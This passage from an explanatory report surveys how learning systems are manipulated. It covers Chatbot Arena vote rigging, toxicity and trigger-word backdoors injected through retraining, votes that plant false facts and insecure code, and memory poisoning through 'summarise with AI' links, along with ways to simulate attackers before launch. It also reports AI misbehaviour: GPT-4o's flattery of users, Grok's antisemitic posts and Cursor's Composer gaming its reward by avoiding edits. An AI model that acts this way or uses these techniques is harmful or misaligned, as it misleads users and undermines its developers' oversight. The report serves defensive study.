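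Yang and Gong measured manipulation of real products, which is stronger evidence than any experiment on a copied dataset. But they did not measure how many later viewers saw or clicked on the planted recommendation, so the effect on people is unknown. For each target, the videos whose recommendation lists the attack reached had over 600,000 views in total, but most of those views came before the attack. The study is also old. Google had already described a deep-learning recommender by the time the paper appeared, and Yang and Gong say they don't know whether their attack would work on it.

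Evidence about real attackers is mostly anecdotal. Lam and Riedl mention that Amazon had found abuse of its recommenders at least twice, and that some eBay sellers bought good ratings from other members. They began their study partly because a longtime MovieLens member was convinced that people were promoting new films with fake ratings. They looked hard for such ratings and found none.

### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

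Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. A high ranking is valuable publicity. The ranking is an online learner because the site keeps re-estimating every model's rating as votes come in.

The ratings r come from a formula for the chance that model a beats model b:

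P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_b − r_a)/400))

The site calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes together. Models with similar ratings should win about equally often against each other. A model rated ten points above another should win only 51.4% of their battles, or 5,144 out of 10,000. If these were the only two models, adding 289 rigged votes for the lower-rated one to those 10,000 would reverse their order.

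An attacker first has to find out which model wrote each answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* shows that this is fairly easy.

In that 2025 paper, researchers at Google and several universities trained simple programs to recognise a model by the words it uses. With well-chosen requests, the programs identified most of the models tested with more than 95% accuracy. The attacker then votes for the favoured model whenever it appears. The researchers simulated this attack on an offline copy of the leaderboard, assuming 95% accuracy, and worked out what it would take to move each of four leading models to first place.

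| Model | Rank at the start | Votes already recorded | Rigged votes to reach first place | Requests the attacker must submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2 | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 19,307 | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The attacker needs far more requests than votes because the site picks the models at random, so it takes repeated requests to get the right one. A limit on daily use would make this slow or expensive.

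*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can use nearly every vote to raise a target model's ranking. Chatbot Arena fits all the ratings together, so a vote between two models also affects the ratings of other models. If a rival owes its high rating partly to wins over a third model, repeatedly voting against the third model makes those wins count for less and lowers the rival's rating. In simulations with about 1.7 million real votes and 20,000 rigged ones, this method raised the target models by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared. In one test, it raised the target by five or six places even when the target never appeared.

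These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew every model's identity. In several of the tests, the model also began in 92nd place out of 129, where gaining ten places matters much less than moving from second to first. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the two versions of the method gained an average of five and three places.

One part of the attack, identifying which model wrote an answer, works on the live Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) traced 64 private models to ten companies by asking models on the site to identify themselves. The researchers chose this method because the site discards votes cast after such an exchange, which kept their own votes out of the ranking. Min and colleagues' program also recognised between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers it received from the live site. But both teams that simulated vote rigging kept their rigged votes off the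 public leaderboard, so their results demonstrate a vulnerability and do not measure actual manipulation. Chatbot Arena said in the Google-led team's 2025 paper that it knew of no attempts to rig the ranking. It already had some protection against automated voting and was adding more, including a login.

Leaderboards with more votes are harder to manipulate, though perhaps not hard enough to prevent it. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) concludes that manipulation is feasible on leaderboards with about 100,000 votes, such as those for code and search. Manipulating the main text leaderboard, which has over five million votes, would take more rigged votes, but the paper finds that size gives no exponential protection. This would be expected of a system that gives old and new votes equal weight, as a plain average does.

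The order at the top of a ranking can depend on very few votes, even without an attack. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which models lead. The researchers searched for the votes whose removal would matter most, so removing the same number at random would rarely have this effect. Still, a lead that depends on so few votes is weak evidence that one model is better, so an attacker who reverses it may not make the ranking much less accurate.

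### Coordination without an attack

If 42 fans had watched the popular video in the earlier example and then the obscure one, they would have changed the recommendations exactly as the 42 fake co-visits did. Fans of a new band might agree to do this on the day it releases a song, and few people would call that an attack. Coordination may be the only way for a small group to influence a system in which each person's choices have little effect among millions of others.

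A person can also steer a recommender alone, for private reasons. A listener who enjoys children's songs with her daughter might skip them on her own account to keep them out of her recommendations. She is only trying to get a useful service, but her skips don't reflect her tastes. If the system also uses them to decide what to show other people, its estimates of those people's tastes become slightly less accurate.

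Automated accounts can be benign. Lam and Riedl note that their fake profiles resembled "filterbots", programs that rate every item to improve recommendations, for instance when few people have rated something. They also suggest that operators protect new films by asking critics or trusted volunteers to supply the first ratings, which would be a coordinated effort to influence what the recommender learns, made with the operator's approval.

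Coordinated groups have particular influence over lists of trending topics that rank topics by how fast they are growing. A few hundred accounts could take a topic from 10 posts an hour to 500, a fifty-fold increase that would rank above a topic growing by a fifth, from 10,000 posts an hour to 12,000. The accounts might belong to a charity's supporters or to a single company that sells places on the list.

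### Why the data alone cannot identify an attack

If three fake profiles and three sincere fans submit the same ratings at the same times, any program that uses only the ratings and their times must treat both groups alike. It will either accept the fake ratings or discard the sincere ones. A more sophisticated program would have the same problem, because the groups differ only in who controls the accounts and whether the ratings are sincere, which the data doesn't show.

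Real attackers are usually less careful, and a platform can catch many of them. An account that rates 3,404 films stands out, and so does an obscure video that suddenly shares hundreds of viewers with one popular video. But Yang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Inference of Suspicious Co-Visitation and Co-Rating Behaviors and Abnormality Forensics for Recommender Systems*, observe that most detection methods rely on prior knowledge of certain properties of the attack. Min and colleagues showed how an attacker can adapt. One of their attacks was easy to detect until the attacker cast about 20% of the votes as a normal user would. The detector's accuracy then fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

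A detector's mistakes also fall mostly on honest users, because they far outnumber fake accounts. Suppose that 100 of a site's 100,000 accounts are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fake accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 90 fake accounts and 999 honest ones. The operator could require stronger evidence before acting, but would then miss more fakes.

A filter that discards surprising input has a similar drawback. Min and colleagues tried removing votes that contradicted the models' past results. At the strictest setting, the filter discarded any vote for a model whose past ratings gave it less than a 30% chance of winning. If all votes are sincere and one model wins 75% of its battles with another, this filter discards the other 25% of the votes. It would also slow the rise of a model that had improved. Even with the filter, the rigged votes raised the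 target six or seven places.

*Leaderboard Hacking* describes an even harder case, in which an attacker chooses the language of the requests. Someone who wanted to promote a model that is unusually good at Indonesian could ask every question in Indonesian and, in principle, vote honestly each time. Indonesian speakers using the site normally would produce the same votes.

Platforms therefore need information from outside the ratings and votes, such as whether one person controls several accounts. Knowing this would expose the film producer's three fake profiles, but not three real people the producer had paid to watch and praise the film. Whether those people's ratings should count depends on what the site allows.

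## How have chatbots been steered by their users since Tay?

Since Tay, researchers have shown in the laboratory that hostile users can teach a chatbot to be abusive or repeat falsehoods if its developer trains it on their conversations or votes. The best-documented failures in live products happened differently. In April 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter people, partly because OpenAI had relied more on users' votes in training it. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic abuse on X, and xAI blamed instructions that made Grok imitate the posts around it. By 2026, businesses were trying to plant advertising in the memories of AI assistants.

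| Case | Channel of influence | Who supplied the input | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive conversations (2023) | Changed parameters | Programs posing as hostile users | Laboratory |
| Poisoned votes (2025) | Changed parameters | One hostile user, simulated | Laboratory |
| ChatGPT's flattery (April 2025) | Changed parameters | Ordinary users | Live product |
| Grok's posts (July 2025) | Temporary context, according to xAI | People posting on X | Live product |
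| Planted memories (2026) | Stored memory, private to each user | Businesses promoting themselves | Live products, success unknown |

### Training on conversations

In dialog-based learning, a developer periodically retrains a chatbot on its recent conversations. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, measured how much abuse one round of retraining could teach. The training uses each line that a user wrote as an example of what the bot should say in the same situation. The bot's own lines serve only as context, since training on them would reinforce its mistakes. If c is the last three turns of the conversation and r is the user's next line, made up of the words r₁, r₂ and so on, training adjusts the parameters to increase

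Σₜ log P(rₜ | c, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

The sum rises as the bot assigns a higher probability to each word of the user's line. A hostile user who answers a polite remark with an insult therefore gives the bot an example of answering politeness with insults. That user fully controls the answer in the example, but cannot write the bot's lines or alter other people's conversations.

Weeks and colleagues attacked two chatbots. They made the first, DD-BART, by training a small language model on about 13,000 everyday English conversations. The second was a version of BlenderBot, which Facebook had trained on conversations chosen to show empathy, knowledge and personality (the company designed a later version, BlenderBot 3, to keep learning after release). The researchers simulated all the users, friendly and hostile, with programs. They poisoned between 1% and 40% of the conversations, retrained each bot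 on 60,000 examples, and counted toxic replies to 1,000 polite and 1,000 abusive prompts. They repeated the whole procedure five times. The table gives the results for their most elaborate attack, in which the hostile user was a chatbot trained on abusive exchanges from Reddit.

| Conversations poisoned | DD-BART, polite prompts | DD-BART, abusive prompts | BlenderBot, polite prompts | BlenderBot, abusive prompts |
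|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.64% | 0.04% | 0.58% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 9.58% | 0.20% | 4.64% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 37.80% | 2.66% | 24.38% |
| 30% | 21.98% | 60.52% | 7.60% | 40.06% |
| 40% | 35.40% | 66.54% | 8.70% | 42.88% |

At a hostile share of 1%, the people who received abuse were mostly those who had been abusive themselves. DD-BART gave a toxic reply to about one abusive prompt in ten, but to only one polite prompt in 800. The second figure is a rough estimate because it comes from about six replies out of 5,000. At that rate, a bot that answered a million polite messages a day would send about 1,200 toxic replies a day. In a standard test, the program that counted toxic replies missed about a third of the toxic comments and rarely flagged harmless ones, so the true rates were probably somewhat higher.

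An attacker needed a much larger share of the conversations to spoil the bot for polite users. A few accounts could hardly supply 30% of the conversations of an established product with millions of users. A crowd might manage it on the day a new bot is released, or at any time if the bot has few users.

The attack's success also depended on what the hostile users wrote. When random abusive tweets poisoned 30% of conversations, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 1.5% of polite prompts, compared with 22% when the abusive chatbot supplied the hostile messages. Weeks and colleagues suggest that abuse is easier to learn when it fits the conversation. Their abusive chatbot took some work to build, since it was toxic only 40% of the time until they added a filter that chose its most toxic lines. An off-the-shelf language model told to be rude needed no training but was only slightly more effective than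 the tweets on polite prompts. The differences were smaller on abusive prompts, and when 1% of conversations were poisoned, the random tweets did slightly more harm to DD-BART than the abusive chatbot did.

BlenderBot resisted better than the other bot, especially when people were polite to it. Weeks and colleagues suspect its carefully chosen training data was the reason. The comparison can't confirm that, because the two bots also differed in size and design, and a different program played each bot's friendly users.

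### Abuse on a chosen word

The attacks in the table were indiscriminate, meaning the attacker could not choose which prompts would produce abuse. Weeks and colleagues also tried a triggered attack, or backdoor, which makes the bot abusive when a particular word appears but otherwise leaves its behaviour normal. To plant the backdoor, the hostile user writes a harmless sentence containing the word, lets the bot answer, and then writes something abusive. Because the training context covers three turns, the word and the abuse end up in the same training example.

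With 10% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75% of prompts that contained the trigger word and to 1.3% of polite prompts without it. At 1%, the attack almost never worked. At 10%, BlenderBot gave toxic replies to only 6% of trigger prompts, but this rose to 71% when the hostile program repeated itself more. Repetition also makes an attack easier to spot, since a developer can search the training data for unusually frequent phrases.

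The trigger words in the experiment were harmless, such as "flexibly", but an attacker could target members of one religion or political party by choosing a word they use more than other people do. The developer's tests would probably miss the attack, because testers would set it off only if they happened to use that word.

### Attackers who reword their abuse

A developer can try to filter out toxic lines before retraining. This worked well against an attacker who made no effort to hide them. Weeks and colleagues then gave the attacker a program that replaced words with synonyms until a freely available toxicity detector no longer flagged the line. The attacker had no access to the developer's filter. The table shows how often the bots gave toxic replies to abusive prompts after an indiscriminate attack on 30% of conversations.

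| Defence | DD-BART, plain abuse | DD-BART, reworded abuse | BlenderBot, plain abuse | BlenderBot, reworded abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 57% | 40% | 34% |
| The researchers' filter on training data | 6% | 37% | 2% | 16% |
| Google's Perspective filter on training data | 11% | 31% | 11% | 13% |
| The researchers' filter on training data and replies | 5% | 18% | 1% | 14% |

Rewording weakened the attack only slightly when there was no filter, and it restored much of the effect that a filter removed. In the triggered attack on DD-BART, filtering the training data cut toxic replies from 90% to almost none, and rewording brought them back to 47%. On BlenderBot, the same tactic raised toxic replies to only 3%. The attacker there used the more repetitive abuse, and only 16.5% of the reworded lines that got past the free detector also got past the developer's filter.

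The results for plain abuse make the researchers' filter look better than it would be in practice, because the same program chose the attacker's most toxic lines, filtered the training data and scored the bot's replies. It caught about 97% of the toxic lines in the attack on DD-BART, but 66% of toxic comments in the standard test. Perspective, which wasn't used to choose the lines, caught 17% of them at its recommended setting, so Weeks and colleagues made it stricter.

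Weeks and colleagues present Tay as a real attack in which users taught a chatbot to be abusive through conversation, although the public record doesn't establish that Tay learned its abuse this way. Their experiments show that a bot could have, if it was retrained often and a large enough share of its conversations were hostile. However, the bots they tested were tiny by current standards, and the experiments did not model accounts, so they leave out a developer who limits how much each person can contribute.

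### Training on votes

Someone who can only vote thumbs up or thumbs down has much less control, because the model writes every answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes a way around this limit. The attacker is an ordinary user who chooses the prompts and the votes but has no access to the training data or the software. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives the false one a thumbs up and the true one a thumbs down. If the developer later trains on these votes, the model also becomes more likely to give the false answer when somebody asks a plain question.

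The random choice makes the votes more effective. Suppose that the model has only two possible answers to the attacker's prompt and gives the false one with probability p. A vote for the false answer shifts the model in proportion to 1 − p, because an answer that is already almost certain has little room to become more likely. The attacker can cast that vote only when the false answer appears, which happens in a fraction p of attempts. The average effect of an attempt is therefore proportional to

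p(1 − p)

Each attempt achieves the most when the model gives the false answer half the time. If the model gave it only 1% of the time, each attempt would achieve about 4% as much. Hillel and colleagues tested whether models would follow such instructions, and found that GPT-5, then a leading commercial model, produced the false statement 43% of the time. They did not train GPT-5 on any votes.

For the training they used two open models with 7 billion parameters each, and they base their main results on one of these, Zephyr. The main training method, KTO, learns from individual votes. It compares the new model π with the model before training, π₀, through the quantity

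r = log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the prompt and y the answer. A vote in favour of an answer pushes r up and a vote against it pushes r down. If training doubles an answer's probability from 10% to 20%, r goes from 0 to about 0.69.

Each main experiment used 2,000 training examples, of which 10% were poisoned. One patient person could cast those 200 hostile votes. The other 1,800 came from a public collection of ordinary preferences. Hillel and colleagues then tested the model without the attacker's instructions, using both multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

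| What the attacker wanted | Choice of the poisoned answer | Poisoned answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | From 5% to 51%, or 65% if the attack prompts also contained the target question | No clear effect at this scale |
| False financial news | From 34% to 80.7% | No clear effect at this scale |
| Code that skips a standard security check | 53% after the attack | 60% |

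Hillel and colleagues also report 97% for multiple choice and 93% for open questions, but an ordinary user could not have achieved those results. They come from a separate experiment in which the attacker had direct access to the training data and could enter a false statement as the approved answer to a plain question. The researchers ran it to find the most that this kind of training could change.

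Even the ordinary user's results look stronger than they are. A model that guesses between two answers will choose the poisoned one half the time, so 51% may mean that the attack left the model unsure whether the animal exists. The results of 65% and 80.7% are better evidence that it learned the falsehood. But people normally ask a chatbot open questions, and the false facts hardly appeared in answers to those, even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. When the researchers poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time.

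Insecure code is the more worrying result because it appeared in open answers after only 200 hostile votes. The model had presumably seen plenty of code that skips the security check, so the votes only had to make it write such code more often than it already did. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation. A programmer who pastes this code into a product might not notice that it no longer verifies that the server is genuine, because the code still works. Without that check, an attacker can intercept the data.

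The training method probably matters too. The researchers repeated the experiment on invented animals using DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and report figures of 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. These effects look much weaker than KTO's, though the researchers call them comparable.

### When honest votes don't dilute hostile ones

Hillel and colleagues found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. In the financial news experiment, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time. If the model had simply averaged its examples, the hostile 1% would have moved the result by 1%.

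A language model answers millions of different questions, and a vote on one may have almost no effect on another, so ten thousand honest votes about recipes and holiday plans may do almost nothing to correct a false claim about the stock market. An attack's influence depends on the hostile share of the examples relevant to the same answer. For an animal the attackers invented, that share is 100%, because no honest user has voted on it. Recommenders have the same weakness, so an obscure film with one honest rating is easy to promote.

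Honest votes would probably protect popular subjects more. If thousands of people asked a live chatbot about the stock market and voted against false answers, their votes would directly oppose the attacker's. The experiment used a general collection of preferences, so it doesn't show how many such votes the attack could withstand.

Ordinary quality tests would not have revealed the damage. The attacks left Zephyr's score on a short test of general knowledge roughly unchanged. To find the damage, a developer would have needed to ask about the invented animal or inspect the code for the missing check.

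Hillel and colleagues simulated the whole feedback pipeline, including the logs of prompts, answers and votes, and did not attack a live product. A real company might ignore most votes, limit how many it takes from one account, or discard conversations in which a user dictates the possible answers. The researchers say they could not evaluate these private safeguards and that they contacted the major providers about the attack. They show that votes alone can add new content to a model's parameters if the developer trains on them without such checks.

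### ChatGPT's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and admitted having "focused too much on short-term feedback". By Sunday 27 April the company clearly saw the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, a process that took about 24 hours.

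OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so users influenced the model through changes to its parameters. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

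A small shift in the weights of such signals can reverse which answer wins. Suppose that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' votes have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer's lead is

0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w

The flattering answer outscores the honest one once w exceeds one third. These scores are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own scores or weights. But the example shows how a company could add a useful signal, see no harm from small amounts of it, and then cross a threshold by combining it with other changes.

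OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment and did not say how much of the flattery came from the votes. The update also included fresher training data and changes to memory. OpenAI had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The votes therefore probably contributed to the flattery, but may not have been the main cause.

Neither of OpenAI's explanations mentions hostile or coordinated voting. People who prefer to hear that they are right can produce this result by voting sincerely. A company could therefore remove every fake account and still have the problem. Collecting more votes would not help either, because most of the extra voters would share the preference. Weeks and colleagues' abusive lines and Hillel and colleagues' false facts differ from what honest users want, whereas ChatGPT's training gave users more of what they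 had approved of.

This also explains why one of OpenAI's main tests failed. Before the release, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. It judged the results partly by thumbs up and down, the same kind of vote it had used in training, and the new version did well. Some expert testers said that it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the users approved of it. These users were not malicious, and OpenAI's safety tests concentrated mostly on harm that a malicious user might do.

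### Grok and the posts around it

On 8 July 2025 Grok, which answers people publicly on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced the behaviour to an update that had gone live the night before and stayed in place for 16 hours. The update restored old instructions for Grok to match the tone and context of a post, reply like a human and not worry about offending people. According to xAI, these led Grok to follow hateful posts earlier in the same thread instead of refusing or answering responsibly.

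On this explanation, Grok learned nothing from the people who posted. Its replies depended on three things, which can be written as

P(reply | s, h, θ)

where s is the company's instructions, h the earlier posts in the thread and θ the model's parameters. The update changed s, and users supplied h. This is influence through temporary context. A person who started a new thread would have left the hateful posts behind, though the faulty instructions would still have applied. xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", a phrase that Wccftech quotes from its apology.

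On 9 July Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, which fits the company's account. But on 12 July, in a post that Maginative (2025) reproduces, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the behaviour through the instructions and that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. The two explanations are compatible, because instructions to copy a hostile tone may do more damage in a model whose training data contained a lot of hostile text.

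Engadget reports that some of Grok's Nazi references came without any prompting, so the thread alone cannot explain everything. Maginative describes an exchange in which a user asked Grok only to identify someone in a screenshot, and Grok accused a woman of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. The request was neutral, though the screenshot or the earlier posts may have contributed. Czopek (2025) notes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

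xAI said it had found the responsible instructions by removing parts and observing the results. That is a sound method, because it changes s while h and θ stay the same. Testing Musk's explanation would require the opposite comparison, in which a different model receives the same instructions and the same threads. xAI published Grok's new instructions afterwards, but people outside the company could not run either test on the system as it had been on 8 July.

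A model could also learn from such an episode. Czopek describes Grok as trained partly on posts from X, where it publishes its own replies. If xAI later trained a model on the 8 July threads without removing the abuse, the effect would move from temporary context into the model's parameters. None of these accounts claims that this has happened.

### Advertising in an assistant's memory

Many AI assistants now store notes about each user and use them in later conversations. An outsider who adds a false note can influence the assistant's advice for months without retraining the model. Security researchers call this memory poisoning, and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists it as a distinct technique.

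Microsoft (2026) found businesses trying to plant notes in AI assistants' memory for marketing. A company puts a "summarise with AI" button on its website, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Along with the request for a summary is an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that as a note, it may later treat the company's claim about itself as the visitor's own preference.

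Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including health and financial services, and one sold security products. Some of the requests tried to store a whole advertisement. Free software exists that adds such buttons to a website.

There is good evidence that companies are trying to steer assistants with these links, but much weaker evidence that it works. Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or whether any recommendation changed. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. It also sells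 security products, and its post explains how to use them to search for these links.

The assistant's user is the victim of this attack, although the instruction arrives as if the user had typed it. Each note affects only one user, so a company needs a separate click for every memory it wants to change. In a shared store like the one Tablan and colleagues built, a single successful note could reach every connected agent.

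A user can delete a false saved note, but has to suspect something first, and a recommendation for a real company looks normal. Microsoft adds that many of the sites host comments or forums. An assistant that has stored a site as authoritative might also treat strangers' posts there as authoritative, which would give those strangers some influence too.

### Products that learn from their users now

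Products learn from their users at very different speeds. By early May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, or about one every two and a half months. It said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes were one of the signals it used to train its models. Weeks and colleagues noted in 2023 that OpenAI said it trained on ChatGPT conversations, and that Replika, a companion app with over 10 million downloads, trained on its users' conversations to personalise its replies.

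The code editor Cursor updates its models much faster, releasing new versions of Tab and Composer as often as every few hours. According to Jain, most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid workers' judgments and release a new model every few months. Frequent releases help because Tab's training method uses the current version's choices to estimate how the model should change, and data from an older version can make that estimate wrong.

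The first results were good for users. The Tab model that Cursor described in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. Composer's gains were smaller. In a live-user comparison that Jackson and colleagues published in March 2026, its edits stayed in the programmer's code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

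Users' behaviour changes the parameters of both products, and Cursor's accounts mention no attack on either. The company's problems came from its own reward rules. At one stage, training taught Composer to ask clarifying questions before risky edits, because the rules never penalised it for code it had not written. The share of replies containing edits fell until Cursor's staff noticed and changed the rule. A hostile group could try to exploit a similar gap, for example by rewarding the model for doing nothing.

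Attackers would find it difficult to steer Cursor's Composer model with hostile feedback, because the model receives so much input and Cursor tests each version before release. But they could see the result of an attempt within hours and try again. Most feedback on an edit currently arrives within an hour, though Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as the model takes on longer tasks.

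Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would learn from a much smaller group. Five insincere accounts would make up 10% of the users at a company with 50 programmers, compared with 0.005% of 100,000 users.

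## How can hostile experience be simulated before launch?

Developers can simulate hostile experience by running a private copy of the system and letting it learn from a group of users that includes attackers. Repeating this with different sequences of experience produces many possible later versions, which testers examine along with the launch version.

### The procedure

Testers first copy the whole learning pipeline into an environment that real users cannot reach. The copy needs everything that turns a message into a change in the system, including the logs, the filters that select what to learn from, and the update rule and its schedule. It also needs every function that can produce output. A copy of Tay's language software alone would have lacked the "repeat after me" game. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook isolated a simulation of this kind. Its simulated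 users must not reach real people, distort the company's usage statistics or overload the live service.

The testers then set the attackers' limits, such as how many accounts they have, how often each can write, what they know about the system and how soon they see the effect of their input. Facebook's simulator enforces such limits through a layer of software between the simulated users and the platform. That layer can slow an attacker down or hide information from it. Testers can also use it to try out a proposed restriction before anybody changes the platform's code.

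Next, the testers mix the attackers with ordinary users, whose input dilutes the attack. The ordinary users need to discuss the subjects that the attackers target, or the test will exaggerate the danger. The testers also need a control run with no attackers, because a system can get worse by learning from sincere people.

The system now learns on its normal schedule through several updates. Simulated time can pass faster than real time, so a month of weekly retraining takes only as long as the computation. Ahlgren and colleagues warn that when the simulation runs on real software, simulated users who act too fast can cause timing errors unrelated to the attack.

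After each update, the testers save the new version and question it from fresh accounts that took no part in the attack. They should use a disposable copy for this, because an online learner may learn from the test. Facebook's engineers had a similar difficulty, since even reading a message changes the platform by marking the message as read.

Finally, the testers stop the attack. They let one copy keep learning from ordinary users alone to see whether the damage fades. On another, they try the company's emergency measures, such as restoring an earlier version or deleting the hostile accounts' contributions. Then they ask the same questions again.

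### Where the attacks come from

The attacker can be a fixed script, a recording, a person, a language model or a program trained to do damage. The ratings below are rough judgements, since nobody appears to have compared all five on one system.

| Source of the attack | Cost | Realism | What it tends to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Very low | Low, because it never reacts | Known weaknesses and functions that fail on a fixed command |
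| Replay of a past attack | Low once the logs exist | Real wording, but aimed at another system | Old faults that have returned |
| Paid people | High, and paid again for every run | High for individuals, lower for crowds | Indirect wording and tricks that depend on context |
| Language model playing a user | Low to moderate | Reacts to replies, but may be too polite or repetitive | Many variations on a strategy someone has described |
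| Trained attacker | High, because it needs many trials | Often unlike a person | Damaging sequences that nobody thought of |

Testers can run the same script on every new version and see at once whether a fault has come back, but a script doesn't adapt to what the system does. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2020) shows how much this can matter for programs that learn by trial and reward. Under mild conditions, the number of steps an attacker needs grows polynomially with the number of situations the learner can be in if the attacker follows the learner's progress, and exponentially if the attacker ignores it. As an illustration of the difference, 20² is 400, while 2²⁰ is over a million. The attacker in that paper alters rewards directly, so the result does not carry over exactly to users of a chatbot, but a script's failure to corrupt a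 system is still weak evidence that an adaptive attacker would fail too.

A replay uses real attackers' messages, but those attackers were responding to a different system. Once the new bot replies differently, the next recorded message may make no sense. *RecSim* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2019), a Google article about simulating recommenders, describes the same limitation in ordinary data. Recorded ratings are little help in predicting the long-term effects of a recommender that behaves very differently from the one in use when people gave them.

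### Paid human attackers

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues paid online workers to attack a program that detects offensive messages. Each worker had to write a message that would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger, and earned a point if the program marked it as safe. Workers could earn up to five points and had two tries for each, so they could learn from a failed attempt. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the program on them and asked workers to attack the new version.

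The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The researchers then showed them part of a conversation and asked them to continue it, which raised the score to 2.89. Workers could now insult somebody with words that were harmless in isolation. In one example, a speaker says they love to read, and the other replies that reading the menu doesn't count. Context may have helped more than the score suggests. According to a more detailed count in the paper, 77% of messages in that round got past the programs, which with two independent tries per point would give a score of about 4.7.

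People who had to beat the program also wrote differently from people who were simply asked to be offensive. In samples of 100 messages from each group, none of the attackers' messages contained profanity, compared with 13% of the other group's. The attackers' messages used negation nearly twice as often (23% against 12%) and more figurative language (19% against 11%). A tester who relied on a list of slurs would have missed most of the attackers' messages.

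The workers in Dinan and colleagues' study attacked a filter and were not trying to teach it anything. Their method still suits an online learner, because a developer may use this kind of filter to decide which conversations a chatbot learns from. The largest drawback is that every new version and every repeated run needs more human work. The workers also attacked separately, whereas Tay's attackers read each other's discoveries on a forum. A company could imitate that by giving its testers a shared chat room.

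### Language models and trained attackers

A language model can play a hostile user thousands of times for the price of the computing, and it can react to what the system says, but making it realistic is harder. Weeks and colleagues had to filter their abusive chatbot's lines to make it reliably abusive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to play most of their users, but in one of four situations they judged it too unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini instead.

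With scripts, replays and most language-model users, somebody has to think of the strategy first. *PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker that searches for its own strategy through reinforcement learning. The attacker adds fake user activity to a recommender, receives a reward based on how well the attack worked, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. It needs very little knowledge of the recommender. This is the control problem that Zhang and colleagues set out for online learners, applied to fake users.

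A recommender can have too many items for a fake user to try one by one. Song and colleagues therefore arranged the items as a binary tree, so that fourteen two-way decisions are enough to reach any one of 16,384 items. They tested the attacker on eight common recommendation methods and four real datasets, and report good results across various recommenders.

In a launch test, the attacker's goal could be to choose a strategy π that maximises

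E[H(θ_T)], using at most M hostile inputs

where H(θ_T) is the harm that fresh users meet after the last update, and E is the average over repeated runs. The limit M is essential. Without it, the program would probably just flood the system.

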